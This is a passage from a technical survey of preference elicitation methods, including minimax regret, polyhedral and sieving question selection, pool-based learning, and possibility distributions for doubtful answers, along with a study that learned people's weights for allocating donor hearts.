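Benabbou and colleagues avoid this by asking only one kind of comparison. One option has the best possible score on the criteria in some group A and the worst possible score on all the others. The other has the same score, λ, on every criterion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first is worth v(A) and the second λ, so the person's answer puts a lower or upper limit on a single weight, v(A).

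Suppose a person is choosing between two laptops. The first is perfect on speed and battery life but worst on everything else, and the second scores 0.6 on every criterion. If the person prefers the first, then speed and battery life together have a weight of at least 0.6, and so does every larger group of criteria that contains both.

Benabbou and colleagues prove that the learner can then ignore the other weights without error, because the rest can always be filled in if the 19 weights respect their limits and the ordering among themselves. The linear program for a pair of alternatives shrinks to at most 19 unknowns and 27 ordering constraints.

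They also give an algorithm that solves this smaller problem without linear programming. It sets the weights that favour the rival as high as possible and those that favour the recommendation as low as possible. Where this would give a group less weight than a smaller group inside it, the algorithm adjusts whichever of the two weights reduces the rival's advantage less. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of criteria.

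The table gives the average number of seconds needed to compute minimax regret once, before the person has answered any questions.

| Criteria | Alternatives | Ordinary comparisons | Restricted questions, linear programs | Restricted questions, direct algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 150 | 26.4 | 3.9 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 276 | 57.8 | 0.014 |

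With five criteria, restricting the questions saves little time by itself, and nearly all the speedup comes from the direct algorithm that the restriction makes possible. In the largest problem, the restriction and the algorithm together reduce the time from more than four and a half minutes to 14 milliseconds.

The learner still has to choose the group and the score λ. Raising λ makes one answer more informative and the other less, so the learner looks for the λ at which both answers would leave the same minimax regret. Checking all 1,022 possible groups for ten criteria would be slow, so the learner considers only those that determine the regret between the current recommendation and its worst opponent, much as the current solution strategy does.

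In simulations, the restriction did not increase the number of questions needed. With five criteria and 150 alternatives, minimax regret fell below 10% of its starting value after about 20 questions, about as many as the current solution strategy needed when it compared real alternatives. With ten criteria and 1,000 alternatives, reaching that level also took about 20 questions, whereas random questions of the same restricted kind left regret above 70% of its starting value. The actual loss was already below 10% of initial minimax regret after about eight questions.

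So this shortcut keeps the full regret guarantee, and any drawback is for the person, who has to imagine laptops that are perfect in some respects and terrible in all others. That may be harder than comparing two real laptops. The simulated users answered every question correctly and without effort, so the experiments can't be used to measure any added difficulty.

### Planning several questions together

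The methods described so far choose one question at a time. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) studies how to choose a whole list of questions in advance so that the final recommendation is as good as possible under the least favourable answers. This suits paper questionnaires, or studies in which everyone must get the same questions.

With only 15 alternatives, there are about 29 trillion lists of ten comparisons. Each list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers, and each pattern leaves a different feasible set and may lead to a different recommendation. To score a list, the learner has to find the pattern with the worst outcome.

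Vayanos and colleagues prove that even scoring one given list is NP-hard, including when there are only two alternatives to recommend. No one knows a method for solving an NP-hard problem that is fast in every case, and finding one would provide fast methods for many other difficult problems. Particular cases of moderate size may still be solvable.

Their result is for maximin, under which asking questions can appear to have no benefit. Ham guarantees a value of 7 before the first question. Someone with a weight of 0.6 on flavour can't get more than 7 from any of the four sandwiches, so no list of questions can raise the guaranteed value. Two questions can still reduce minimax regret to zero. Vayanos and colleagues prove that questions never improve the maximin guarantee when the alternatives form a convex set, meaning any two can be blended in any proportion. They also develop a version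 for minimax regret, which applies when the possible recommendations can be listed.

Their main practical contribution is an exact reformulation of the nested problem as one mixed-binary linear program, which standard solvers accept. They give each answer pattern its own recommendation and use yes-or-no variables to choose the alternatives in each question. The program's size grows moderately with the number of alternatives when the number of questions is fixed, but exponentially with the number of questions.

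A method related to constraint generation handles lists of eight to ten questions by adding answer patterns instead of rivals. The solver plans the questions for a few patterns, finds the pattern under which this plan does worst, adds it and plans again. It stops when its upper and lower bounds are close enough to guarantee that the list is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. The model also allows for errors in the answers, up to a set total.

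When the learner can adapt to the answers, the ideal plan is a tree with a different next question after every answer, which is even harder to compute. Vayanos and colleagues instead plan a fixed list of questions, ask the first one, and then plan again. The resulting sequence is no longer guaranteed to be the best possible, but in their simulations it did better than existing methods on worst-case value and worst-case regret.

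### Searching over weights instead of routes

For some problems, finding the best alternative is hard even when the weights are known. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the best round trip through a set of cities, and 300 cities allow more than 10⁶⁰⁰ trips. If distance, time and other objectives all matter, the learner has to search for good trips while learning the weights.

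*RIGA* does this with a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates, combines and randomly alters them, and selects the best. It combines sets of weights, rather than trips as most such algorithms would, and an existing algorithm then finds a good trip for each set. The learner uses minimax regret to choose pairs from this small group of trips and asks the person to compare them. The answers shrink the feasible set, and the next generation of weights comes from what is left.

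*RIGA*'s computing time and number of questions grow only polynomially if the population size and number of generations are limited, minimax regret is quick to compute, and a good trip is quick to find once the weights are known. *RIGA* needed at most 25 questions on problems with 300 cities and seven objectives. An earlier interactive genetic algorithm needed 30 to 60 on problems with 150 cities and six objectives.

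However, the learner computes regret only against the trips in its population. If that regret is zero, no trip it has generated could be better, but one it hasn't generated might be. An exact method by the same researchers works through the corners of the feasible set and guarantees an optimal or nearly optimal trip, but its computing time and number of questions can grow exponentially.

### Choosing questions from a precomputed pool

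Another approach is to do the slow computation before questioning begins. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) set out to improve on Choice Perceptron, an earlier method that calls a solver twice for every question. The first call finds the best solution under the current weights, and the second finds one that is good but different from the first. Choice Perceptron took 52 seconds per question on a routing problem with 20 stops.

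Their own method works as follows:

1. Before the session, generate a pool of 10,000 random solutions. These can be *relaxed* solutions, which break some of the rules as long as a person could still compare them. For example, a route may collect less than the required minimum reward.
2. Group the pool into clusters of solutions with similar scores on the objectives.
3. Start 25 sets of weights (an *ensemble*) from different random values.
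4. For each question, pick two clusters at random and take the highest-ranked solution from each.
5. Ask the person to compare the two, then refit all 25 sets of weights to all the answers so far.
6. At the end, average the 25 sets and call the solver once to find the best valid solution.

The ranking in step 4 combines quality with uncertainty. At question t, a solution's rank depends on

(1 − 1/t) × (average value over the ensemble) + (1/t) × (disagreement within the ensemble).

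Suppose solution A has an average value of 6 and a disagreement of 1, while solution B has an average value of 5 and a disagreement of 4. B ranks higher at the second question, by 4.5 to 3.5, but A ranks higher at the tenth, by 5.5 to 4.9. So the early questions explore solutions whose value is uncertain, and the later ones are mostly about solutions that are probably good.

Selecting a question only requires sorting two clusters, which takes time proportional to m log m, where m is the number of solutions in the larger cluster. The difficulty of the routing problem doesn't affect this time, because selection doesn't use the solver. The table gives the average seconds per question.

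| Problem | Choice Perceptron | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| PC configuration | 0.54 | 0.004 |
| Routing, 10 stops | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Routing, 20 stops | 52.2 | 0.004 |
| Routing, 100 stops | over 300 (stopped) | 0.050 |

Generating the pool for 100 stops took just under 20 minutes, but no one has to wait for it.

The weights come from *maximum likelihood*, which looks for the weights that make the observed answers most probable. This requires a model of how people make mistakes. Defresne and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

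1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)).

If A is worth 2 points more than B, the person picks A 88% of the time. When an answer is used to fit the weights, the adjustment is larger if the current weights made that answer less likely. The adjustment is 0.12 of its full size if the chosen option scored 2 points higher than the other under those weights, and 0.88 if it scored 2 points lower. Choice Perceptron makes a full adjustment in both cases.

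The next table compares the results after 100 questions for 20 simulated people. "Loss" is the actual shortfall of the final solution from the person's true best one, not the worst case, as a percentage of the best solution's value. A person is "satisfied" if they are indifferent between the two solutions. SetMargin is another earlier method, which works only with yes-or-no features.

| Problem and method | Average loss | Questions to get below 10% loss | Satisfied |
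|---|---|---|---|
| PC, SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% |
| PC, Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
| PC, pool | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Routing (10 stops), Choice Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |
| Routing (10 stops), pool | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |

In the routing problem, the learner trained on 50 sets of stops and was tested on ten new ones, so it had to learn weights that carry over from one day's deliveries to the next.

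The pool accounts for only part of the improvement. In the routing problem, choosing questions as Choice Perceptron does and changing only how the weights are fitted reduced the number of questions from 66 to 25. In the PC problem, neither the pool nor the new fitting method reduced the loss alone, but together they cut it by two thirds with almost the same number of questions.

Clustering was essential for routing. Without it, 98.3% of the pairs contained two solutions similar enough to belong to the same cluster, the average loss rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, and only 40% of the simulated people were satisfied. Using relaxed solutions increased the loss only slightly. In the PC problem, they gave a loss of 2.2%, compared with 1.9% for a pool of all the roughly 60,000 valid configurations, which took about 30 times as long to generate.

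This method offers fewer guarantees than the others. Because it keeps no feasible set, a mistaken answer doesn't permanently exclude the true weights, but the learner also can't bound the person's possible loss. The method has no rule for when to stop either, and Defresne and colleagues ran it for a fixed 100 questions. Their figures may somewhat overstate its performance, since the simulated people made mistakes according to the same Bradley–Terry model (extended to allow for indifference) that the learner used to fit the weights.

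### Solver calls with real people

A pool works well when random solutions take little computation to generate and are reasonable to compare, which isn't true of every problem. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, which shares two authors with the paper on the pool method, uses solver calls again instead. The person compares explanations of a single step in a puzzle, such as why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6. One explanation may use fewer facts and rules than another and still be harder to follow.

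Choice Perceptron often produced pairs in which one explanation was at least as good as the other on every objective, so the answer was obvious. The new method, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better than the first on at least one objective. It also favours differences on objectives that seem important or that earlier questions have rarely tested. With simulated users, MACHOP reduced the average loss on Sudoku by about 80%.

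The solver calls took 36 seconds per question for Sudoku and 49 for logic-grid puzzles. Deciding in advance which cell or fact to explain next reduced these times to 12.5 and 8.3 seconds but made the explanations slightly worse.

Waiting times were much shorter with real people than with simulated users. In a study of 30 participants solving Sudokus, MACHOP took between 1.4 and 3 seconds per question. The simulated users sometimes preferred complicated explanations, which are slow to compute and which real people seldom wanted. Tests with simulated users can therefore overestimate computing times. They can also overestimate accuracy, because the simulated answers are error-free or neatly random.

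The study also tested whether the learned weights matched people's preferences by having them choose between MACHOP's explanations and the smallest possible ones. After ten questions, they preferred the smallest explanation more often, 52% to 25%. After 30, they chose MACHOP's explanation 71% of the time, compared with 45% for Choice Perceptron's in a separate test against the smallest explanations. Another 20 questions raised MACHOP's figure only to 73%.

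## How many comparisons are needed to learn a set of weights

Sometimes a recommendation isn't enough and the learner has to find the weights themselves, for instance because the alternatives don't exist yet.

### A minimum from counting

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Ten answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so after ten questions a learner can produce at most 1,024 different estimates. If its estimate must always lie within a distance ε of the true weights, every possible set of weights must be within ε of at least one possible estimate.

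With d criteria, only d − 1 weights are free, because the weights add up to 1. Dividing the range of each free weight into steps of size ε gives (1/ε)^(d−1) combinations, and telling these apart takes about (d − 1) × log₂(1/ε) questions. For six criteria and an accuracy of 0.05, that is 5 × log₂(20), or about 22 questions.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Most of the 3.2 million combinations add up to more than 1, and a more careful count based on volumes lowers the minimum to 14. Allowing a third answer, such as "too close to call", lowers it again. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of questions grows. Doubling the number of criteria roughly doubles it, while halving ε adds only one question per free weight.

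Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that every method that always reaches its target accuracy needs on the order of this many questions. They take a large collection of weight sets, any two of which are more than 2ε apart. If a method asks too few questions, two of these sets must produce the same answers, so the method gives the same estimate for both. Because the two sets are more than 2ε apart, that estimate must be more than ε away from at least one of them.

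Keeping the number of questions manageable requires an assumption such as a weighted sum. It is not enough to assume that preferences are *monotone*, meaning that a higher score never makes an alternative worse. Suppose each alternative has the same positive score on half of the criteria and zero on the other half. None of them is at least as good as another on every criterion, so under this assumption a person's opinion of one implies nothing about the rest. There are 20 such alternatives with six criteria and 184,756 with 20 criteria. Zilberstein and colleagues use them to prove that finding the best outcome for two people with monotone preferences can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

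### Searching one direction at a time

A learner can come close to the minimum number of comparisons only if it chooses its own questions. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) give an extreme example of what can happen otherwise in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. If one option in every pair is better on all the criteria, the person's answers are always predictable, and the learner can't work out the weights however many answers it gets.

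When the learner can make up its own alternatives, Ge and colleagues use a binary search. They halve the range of possible weights in one direction until it is narrow enough, then move on to the next direction. This takes about five halvings in each of five directions, or 25 questions, for six criteria and an accuracy of 0.05. Zilberstein and colleagues call this method *attribute-wise binary search*.

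The search is efficient if every answer is correct, but after a wrong answer, all later questions in that direction are about the wrong half of the range. Errors are likely because each question compares two alternatives that are equally good for someone whose weights are in the middle of the remaining range. As the range shrinks, the two alternatives become almost equally good for the person being asked too.

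Ge and colleagues deal with errors by asking each question many times and accepting the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the learner concludes that the true weights are close to the current cut and moves on. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the person's advantage over guessing, so someone who is right 51% of the time needs 100 times as many as someone who is right 60% of the time. The method also assumes that each repetition gives an independent answer, but people would probably remember what they said before and repeat their mistakes.

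### Cutting through the centre of the feasible set

Marketing researchers developed another approach, the *polyhedral method*, for conjoint analysis, which estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) describes how to choose questions that shrink the feasible set as quickly as possible. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2003) applies the idea to choices between complete products.

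The method uses the *analytic centre* of the feasible set, the point where the product of the distances to all the sides is largest. This product is zero on every side, so the centre stays away from all of them. Before the first answer, the centre gives every criterion the same weight. In the sandwich example, it starts at w = 0.5. After the person chooses ham over duck, it moves to 0.35, halfway between the new limits of 0 and 0.7.

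Wei and colleagues describe how the polyhedral method builds a question:

1. Find the analytic centre of the feasible set.
2. Fit an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around the set, centred on this point, and find its longest axis. This is roughly the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.
3. Find the two points where the axis leaves the feasible set. They represent two very different people who could both have given the answers so far.
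4. For each of these two people, find the product they would like best, considering only products whose value under the central weights stays within a fixed limit.
5. Ask the real person to choose between the two products.

Because of the limit in step 4, the two products usually have about the same value under the central weights. The cut therefore passes near the centre, and either answer removes roughly half of the feasible set. Since the products suit people whose weights lie at opposite ends of the longest axis, the answer also tends to shorten the set along that axis.

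Toubia and colleagues used their methods in real product design. In one study, 354 people answered online questions about executive education programmes. Each question asked them to choose among four programmes, each described by eight features. A university used the results to revise its programmes. An earlier study tested prototype laptop bags, and later sales were consistent with its predictions. These results suggest that the answers were useful, but they don't show how many questions are needed for a given accuracy.

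Wei and colleagues give two reasons why no one has proved such a limit for the polyhedral method. First, successive cuts can be nearly parallel. If a learner keeps halving a square with parallel cuts, its area shrinks quickly, but the remaining thin strip is as long as the original square, so the weights at its two ends are still far apart. Second, the ellipsoid doesn't control the distance from the centre to the farthest remaining weights, so this distance need not fall by any fixed amount.

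The analytic centre can also be well away from the middle, because old limits still affect it after newer answers have made them irrelevant. In the sandwich example, if the learner keeps the original limit of w ≤ 1 after the person prefers ham to duck, the centre is at 0.27 instead of 0.35.

A learner that cuts through the analytic centre can't predict at the start how many questions it will ask, but it can measure the feasible set at the end to bound the error of its estimate. This bound is reliable only if the person's answers are correct. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* notes that errors carry over from one question to the next and proposes methods that account for them.

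### Cuts at right angles

In June 2026, Wei and colleagues published a *coordinate-wise polyhedral method* that does have a limit. The learner chooses the cuts first and then constructs questions to match. In each round, it finds the smallest ball that encloses the feasible set and makes d − 1 mutually perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre. It can always construct a suitable pair of alternatives, because only the difference between them determines the cut.

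Each round reduces the radius of the smallest enclosing ball to at most √(1 − 1/(d − 1)) times its previous value. With three criteria, two questions are enough to reduce it to 71% or less. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the true weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first question compares an alternative scoring 0, 0.7 and 0.08 with one scoring 0.7, 0 and 0. Two answers reduce the radius from 0.71 to 0.45, slightly below the guaranteed maximum of 0.50.

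The guarantee weakens as the number of criteria grows. With six criteria, a round of five questions is guaranteed to reduce the radius by only 11%, and reaching an accuracy of 0.05 is proved to take at most 165 questions. The method usually does much better than these bounds. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, it converged about as well as the older polyhedral method.

For weighted sums, the theoretical advance is modest because binary search already had a much lower limit on the number of comparisons, also assuming error-free answers. The coordinate-wise method also works for curved value functions of a single quantity, such as money, which the binary search of Ge and colleagues does not cover.

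### Sieving out the alternatives that cannot win

Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, take a different approach, called *iterative sieving*. It finds the best of a large number of alternatives when the learner can only compare two at a time:

1. Take a small random sample of the remaining alternatives.
2. Ask enough comparisons to sort the sample from best to worst.
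3. Drop every alternative that, according to the sorted order, cannot beat the best one in the sample.
4. Repeat until so few alternatives remain that the learner can compare them directly.

Step 3 requires no questions. In the sandwich example, the difference between ham and fish is −1 on flavour and +3 on cheapness. This equals a third of the difference between ham and duck, plus two thirds of a point of cheapness, so the answer about ham and duck also settled ham against fish. With more criteria, the learner uses linear programming to search for such combinations.

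The sample must be large enough for such inferences to be common. The size needed depends on the *conic dimension*, k, which is the length of the longest series of alternatives in which the order of the earlier ones never determines how the next one compares with the first. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that a sample of about 2k alternatives eliminates at least half of the remaining ones on average. The total number of questions therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives.

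Suppose each alternative is a combination of some of n items, such as a route made up of roads. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about n² comparisons are therefore enough to find the best combination, even if there are exponentially many. The computing time can still be exponential, so a problem that needs few comparisons can be impractical to solve. Some problems need few comparisons and little computing time. For example, finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points takes about n log n comparisons and a computing time of about n², where n is the number of possible links.

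Zilberstein and colleagues use sieving to find weights instead of alternatives. They consider only *profiles*, made-up alternatives whose squared scores add up to 1. Each person's favourite profile has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding that profile is the same as finding the weights. Someone who weights flavour and cheapness in the ratio 3 to 4, for example, likes scores of 0.6 and 0.8 best. With six criteria and an accuracy of 0.05, the learner has to sieve millions of profiles.

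### Combining cuts with sieving

Sieving has a proven limit on the number of comparisons it needs, but it needs many when it starts from scratch. Cutting through the analytic centre makes quick progress at first but can stall once the feasible set is small. Zilberstein and colleagues combine the two methods.

In the cutting phase, the learner asks the person to compare two profiles on opposite sides of the analytic centre. The profiles have equal value under the central weights, so the cut passes exactly through the centre, and they differ along the direction in which the feasible set seems widest. The person can also answer "too close to call", which leaves only a narrow band of weights around the cut. This phase lasts up to 30 questions but stops early if the feasible set is small enough.

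Otherwise, the learner takes the profile closest to the centre as its provisional favourite. It drops every profile that can't beat this favourite under any of the remaining weights, then sieves the rest. After sorting each sample, it eliminates profiles using both the sorted order and the cuts from the first phase. This took only seconds for millions of profiles.

If all the answers are correct, the estimate is within ε of the true weights. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the average number of questions is at most of the order of

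d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε)),

plus the questions from the cutting phase. For six criteria and an accuracy of 0.05, this formula comes to around a thousand or more, before multiplying by an unknown constant. It shows that questioning will end but doesn't give a realistic idea of when.

Errors in the person's answers weaken the guarantee, because each inference in the sieving phase multiplies several earlier answers by some number and adds them up, which multiplies their errors too. In the sandwich example the multiplier is only a third, but it can be much larger. The learner can limit these errors by rejecting inferences whose multipliers add up to more than a chosen cap. It may then eliminate fewer profiles per round, so the proved limit on the number of questions may no longer hold. Zilberstein and colleagues set the cap at 4 in the version they used with real people.

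### Simulated comparisons of the methods

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the methods on 20 random sets of weights for six criteria, with a maximum of 250 questions. The first tests had no errors.

| Method | Limit known in advance | Questions needed at high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | no | over 250 (stopped) |
| Sieving alone | yes | over 100 |
| Analytic-centre cuts alone | no | up to about 50 |
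| Minimax regret | no | more than the hybrid |
| Attribute-wise binary search | yes | nearly the same as the hybrid |
| Hybrid | yes | fewer than all except binary search |

To make minimax regret learn weights instead of finding a recommendation, Zilberstein and colleagues redefined regret over all possible profiles, which made every remaining uncertainty about the weights count. The result therefore doesn't show that the hybrid needs fewer questions than minimax regret when the person only wants a recommendation.

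In the second set of tests, the simulated person misjudged the difference in value between two profiles by a random amount. These misjudgments affected binary search most, and the hybrid's estimates had 30% less error. This was the main reason Zilberstein and colleagues chose the hybrid for their study with real people.

With misjudgements of up to 0.1 in either direction, the hybrid was still far from accurate. Its error stayed below 0.35, but the target was 0.05. For comparison, assuming equal weights without asking any questions would give an average error of 0.6 to 0.7 if every set of weights were equally likely.

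### A study on heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues then used the hybrid to learn how people think the United States should allocate donor hearts. In similar earlier surveys, researchers often asked which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked which of two overall results was better, and used a computer to work out which allocation rules would achieve it. One question offered a choice between 9.7 and 10.4 years of life gained per donor heart. The second option also had better survival on the waiting list, but a lower transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities.

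Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the survey. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8, not counting ten more that tested the results. One person needed only 17, fewer than the rough minimum of 22, which is possible because that minimum is approximate and assumes each question has only two possible answers.

Another 22 people, nearly half of the 48 who started, quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the study excluded them. The average of about 40 therefore describes only people who finished. It may be too low for people in general, because anyone who needs more questions has more opportunities to give up.

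The ten test questions used random pairs. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". The match rose to 91.2% with a tolerance of 0.1, which counts an answer as correctly predicted if the chosen option is worth at most 0.1 less than the other under the learned weights. This test is lenient because either choice counts as correct when the two options are that close. The exact figure is more informative, and it is well above chance. The mismatches could come from inaccurate weights, preferences that don't follow a weighted sum, or inconsistent answers, and the test can't distinguish among these causes.

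To check whether the weighted sum was too simple, Zilberstein and colleagues also had language models predict the test answers of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices. They gave the models these explanations and all of each participant's earlier answers.

| Prediction method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Learned weights | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the learned weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |
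| Learned weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The ranges cover three models, at least two of them small. None did better than the learned weights, but the sample is too small to rule out that a language model could do better. With 130 test questions, the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers.

On average, the participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. The other four criteria had average weights between 0.04 and 0.12. Zilberstein and colleagues used these averages to train an allocation policy on records from January to March 2019, then simulated its results for the rest of that year. They compared it with the current policy, which sorts patients into 68 priority tiers, and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years. The last column shows the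 best possible result for a planner who knew in advance which patients and hearts would arrive.

| | Current policy | Most years gained | Trained policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
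| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score as a share of the optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The trained policy reached 0.95 of the optimum, compared with 0.66 for the current policy. However, these scores use the participants' average weights, so they don't show that other people would agree. More than half of the 26 participants had a doctorate, and 15 lived in the US Northeast. A study meant to guide national policy would need a much broader sample.

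The simple rule reached 0.92 without using the learned weights. The trained policy's main advantage over it was a higher transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups. Survival on the waiting list had the second-highest weight but hardly differed between the policies, so learning its weight accurately made almost no difference to which policy scored best.

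## Recording a doubtful answer as a possibility distribution

Most of the methods described so far treat every answer as correct. Possibility theory lets the learner record an answer as probably right, so that it can return to weights that conflict with an earlier answer.

### How one wrong answer defeats the feasible set

Adam and Destercke illustrate the problem with the person whose weight on flavour is 0.9. Duck suits this person better than fish, but they say they prefer fish. The person may be distracted or unsure, or a weighted sum may not describe their preferences well.

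The learner concludes that w is at most 2/3. Later answers can only remove more weights, so 0.9 stays excluded. The learner now recommends cheese, whose worst opponent is ham, and asks the person to compare the two. The person truthfully chooses ham, which puts w between 0.5 and 2/3. Ham is the best sandwich for all those weights, so the learner recommends it, reports zero regret and stops. The person actually loses 2 points, because the duck is worth 9 to them and the ham is worth 7.

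### Possibility, necessity and cuts

A *possibility distribution* π gives each candidate set of weights a degree of plausibility from 0 to 1. A degree of 0 means that the weights are impossible, and 1 means that there is no evidence against them. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so any number of candidates can have a degree of 1. If the learner knows nothing about the weights, every candidate has a degree of 1.

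According to *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2025), the economist G. L. S. Shackle had the idea first and described it as degrees of potential surprise. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, later rediscovered it independently.

Two numbers describe how far the learner should believe a statement A about the weights. The *possibility* of A is the highest degree among the weights that make it true:

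Π(A) = max of π(w) over all w for which A is true.

The *necessity* of A measures how certain it is. It is high only if every weight that would make A false is implausible:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

Suppose every w up to 2/3 has a possibility of 1 and every larger w has a possibility of 0.3. The table shows what follows for the sandwiches.

| Statement | True when | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
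| Cheese is best | w is below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ham is best | w is between 0.5 and 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Duck is best | w is above 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Duck is not best | w is below 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

It is fairly certain that duck isn't the best sandwich, but there is no reason to favour cheese over ham or the reverse. Both are fully possible, and neither is at all certain.

A *cut* is the set of weights whose possibility is at least a given level. Here the cut at any level above 0.3 contains the weights up to 2/3, and the cut at 0.3 or below contains all the weights. Cuts at lower levels always contain those at higher levels. Because each cut is an ordinary set, the learner can calculate regret on it as it would on a feasible set, and Adam and Destercke later use this to choose their questions.

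### An answer with a degree of confidence

Adam and Destercke use this distribution for the wrong answer about fish and duck. Each answer comes with a *confidence degree*, α, from 0 to 1. Weights consistent with the answer keep a possibility of 1, and all other weights get 1 − α. With α = 0.7, the person's true weight of 0.9 has a possibility of 0.3 instead of being ruled out.

The rule follows from the definition of necessity. A confidence of α means the statement "the true weights agree with this answer" has necessity at least α. Many distributions satisfy this condition, including one that rules out all the disagreeing weights. The learner uses the distribution with the highest degrees because it adds the least information beyond the answer.

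If α is 1, the weights that disagree with the answer get a possibility of 0, and the method is the same as cutting the feasible set. If α is 0, every weight keeps a possibility of 1 and the answer has no effect.

An answer with α = 0 is therefore uninformative rather than wrong. *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories* (Dubois, 2019) gives the example of a man called John who says that a president is between 60 and 70 years old, but who may have made it up. If he made it up, the listener has learned nothing about the president's age, whereas a lie would mean that the president is *not* between 60 and 70. A confidence of 0.7 allows for a 30% chance that the answer was made up.

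Adam and Destercke simulate people in this way. With α = 0.7, the simulated person answers correctly 70% of the time and at random the other 30%. If random answers are right half the time, 15% of all answers are wrong.

### Combining several answers

When the person has given several answers, each set of weights has one degree from each answer, and the learner has to combine them into one. The set-based method keeps only the weights that agree with every answer. A *T-norm* extends this to degrees. It is a rule for combining two numbers between 0 and 1 in which the order and grouping don't matter, raising either number never lowers the result, and combining any number with 1 leaves it unchanged. Adam and Destercke consider three:

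- the minimum, min(a, b)
- the product, a × b
- the Łukasiewicz T-norm, max(0, a + b − 1)

In the paper's example, the person next compares ham with duck and chooses duck with a confidence of 0.9. (The paper prints this answer as ham over duck, but its calculation uses duck over ham.) This answer is consistent with weights of at least 0.7 and gives all other weights a possibility of 0.1.

| Weight on flavour | Fish over duck (α = 0.7) | Duck over ham (α = 0.9) | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
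|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Between 2/3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.7 and above | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No weight is consistent with both answers, so the feasible set would be empty. The possibility distribution still ranks the weights, and the person's true weight of 0.9 is now among the most plausible.

The three rules differ only for weights that contradict more than one answer. Suppose the weights w contradict two answers, each given with a confidence of 0.7. The minimum gives w a possibility of 0.3, the same as if w had contradicted only one answer. The product gives 0.09, and the Łukasiewicz T-norm gives 0. Under all three rules, a possibility of 0 can never rise again, so with the Łukasiewicz T-norm two doubtful answers can exclude the true weights permanently, as one wrong answer does in the set-based method. The product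 reaches 0 only if the person is completely certain of an answer.

The minimum depends only on the order of the degrees, so the person can say "fairly sure" or "very sure" without anyone having to decide which numbers those words stand for. The minimum also creates no new levels, which saves computation.

The minimum has a drawback called the *drowning effect*. Once answers contradict each other, less confident answers have no effect, even if they have nothing to do with the contradiction. Suppose the person in the example goes on to compare two made-up sandwiches, and the answer implies with a confidence of 0.5 that w is at least 0.8. This answer counts against weights between 0.7 and 0.8, but their possibility is already 0.3, and the minimum of 0.3 and 0.5 is still 0.3. The product would lower their possibility to 0.15.

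The choice of rule also depends on how the person's mistakes are related. Adam and Destercke link the product to the assumption that answers are independent, and the minimum and the Łukasiewicz T-norm to opposite extremes of dependence. If the last two give similar results, no assumption about dependence is needed.

### The degree of inconsistency

In the example, no weight has a possibility above 0.3 after the second answer. The *degree of inconsistency* is the distance between the highest remaining possibility and 1:

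K = 1 − max of π(w) over all w.

Here K is 0.7 under all three T-norms. K is above 0 only when no set of weights in the chosen model agrees with every answer the person has given.

K can be 0 even when an answer is wrong. This happened after the first answer, because some weights agreed with it. A mistake can be detected only when another answer contradicts it, so the learner has to ask a question whose answer could do so.

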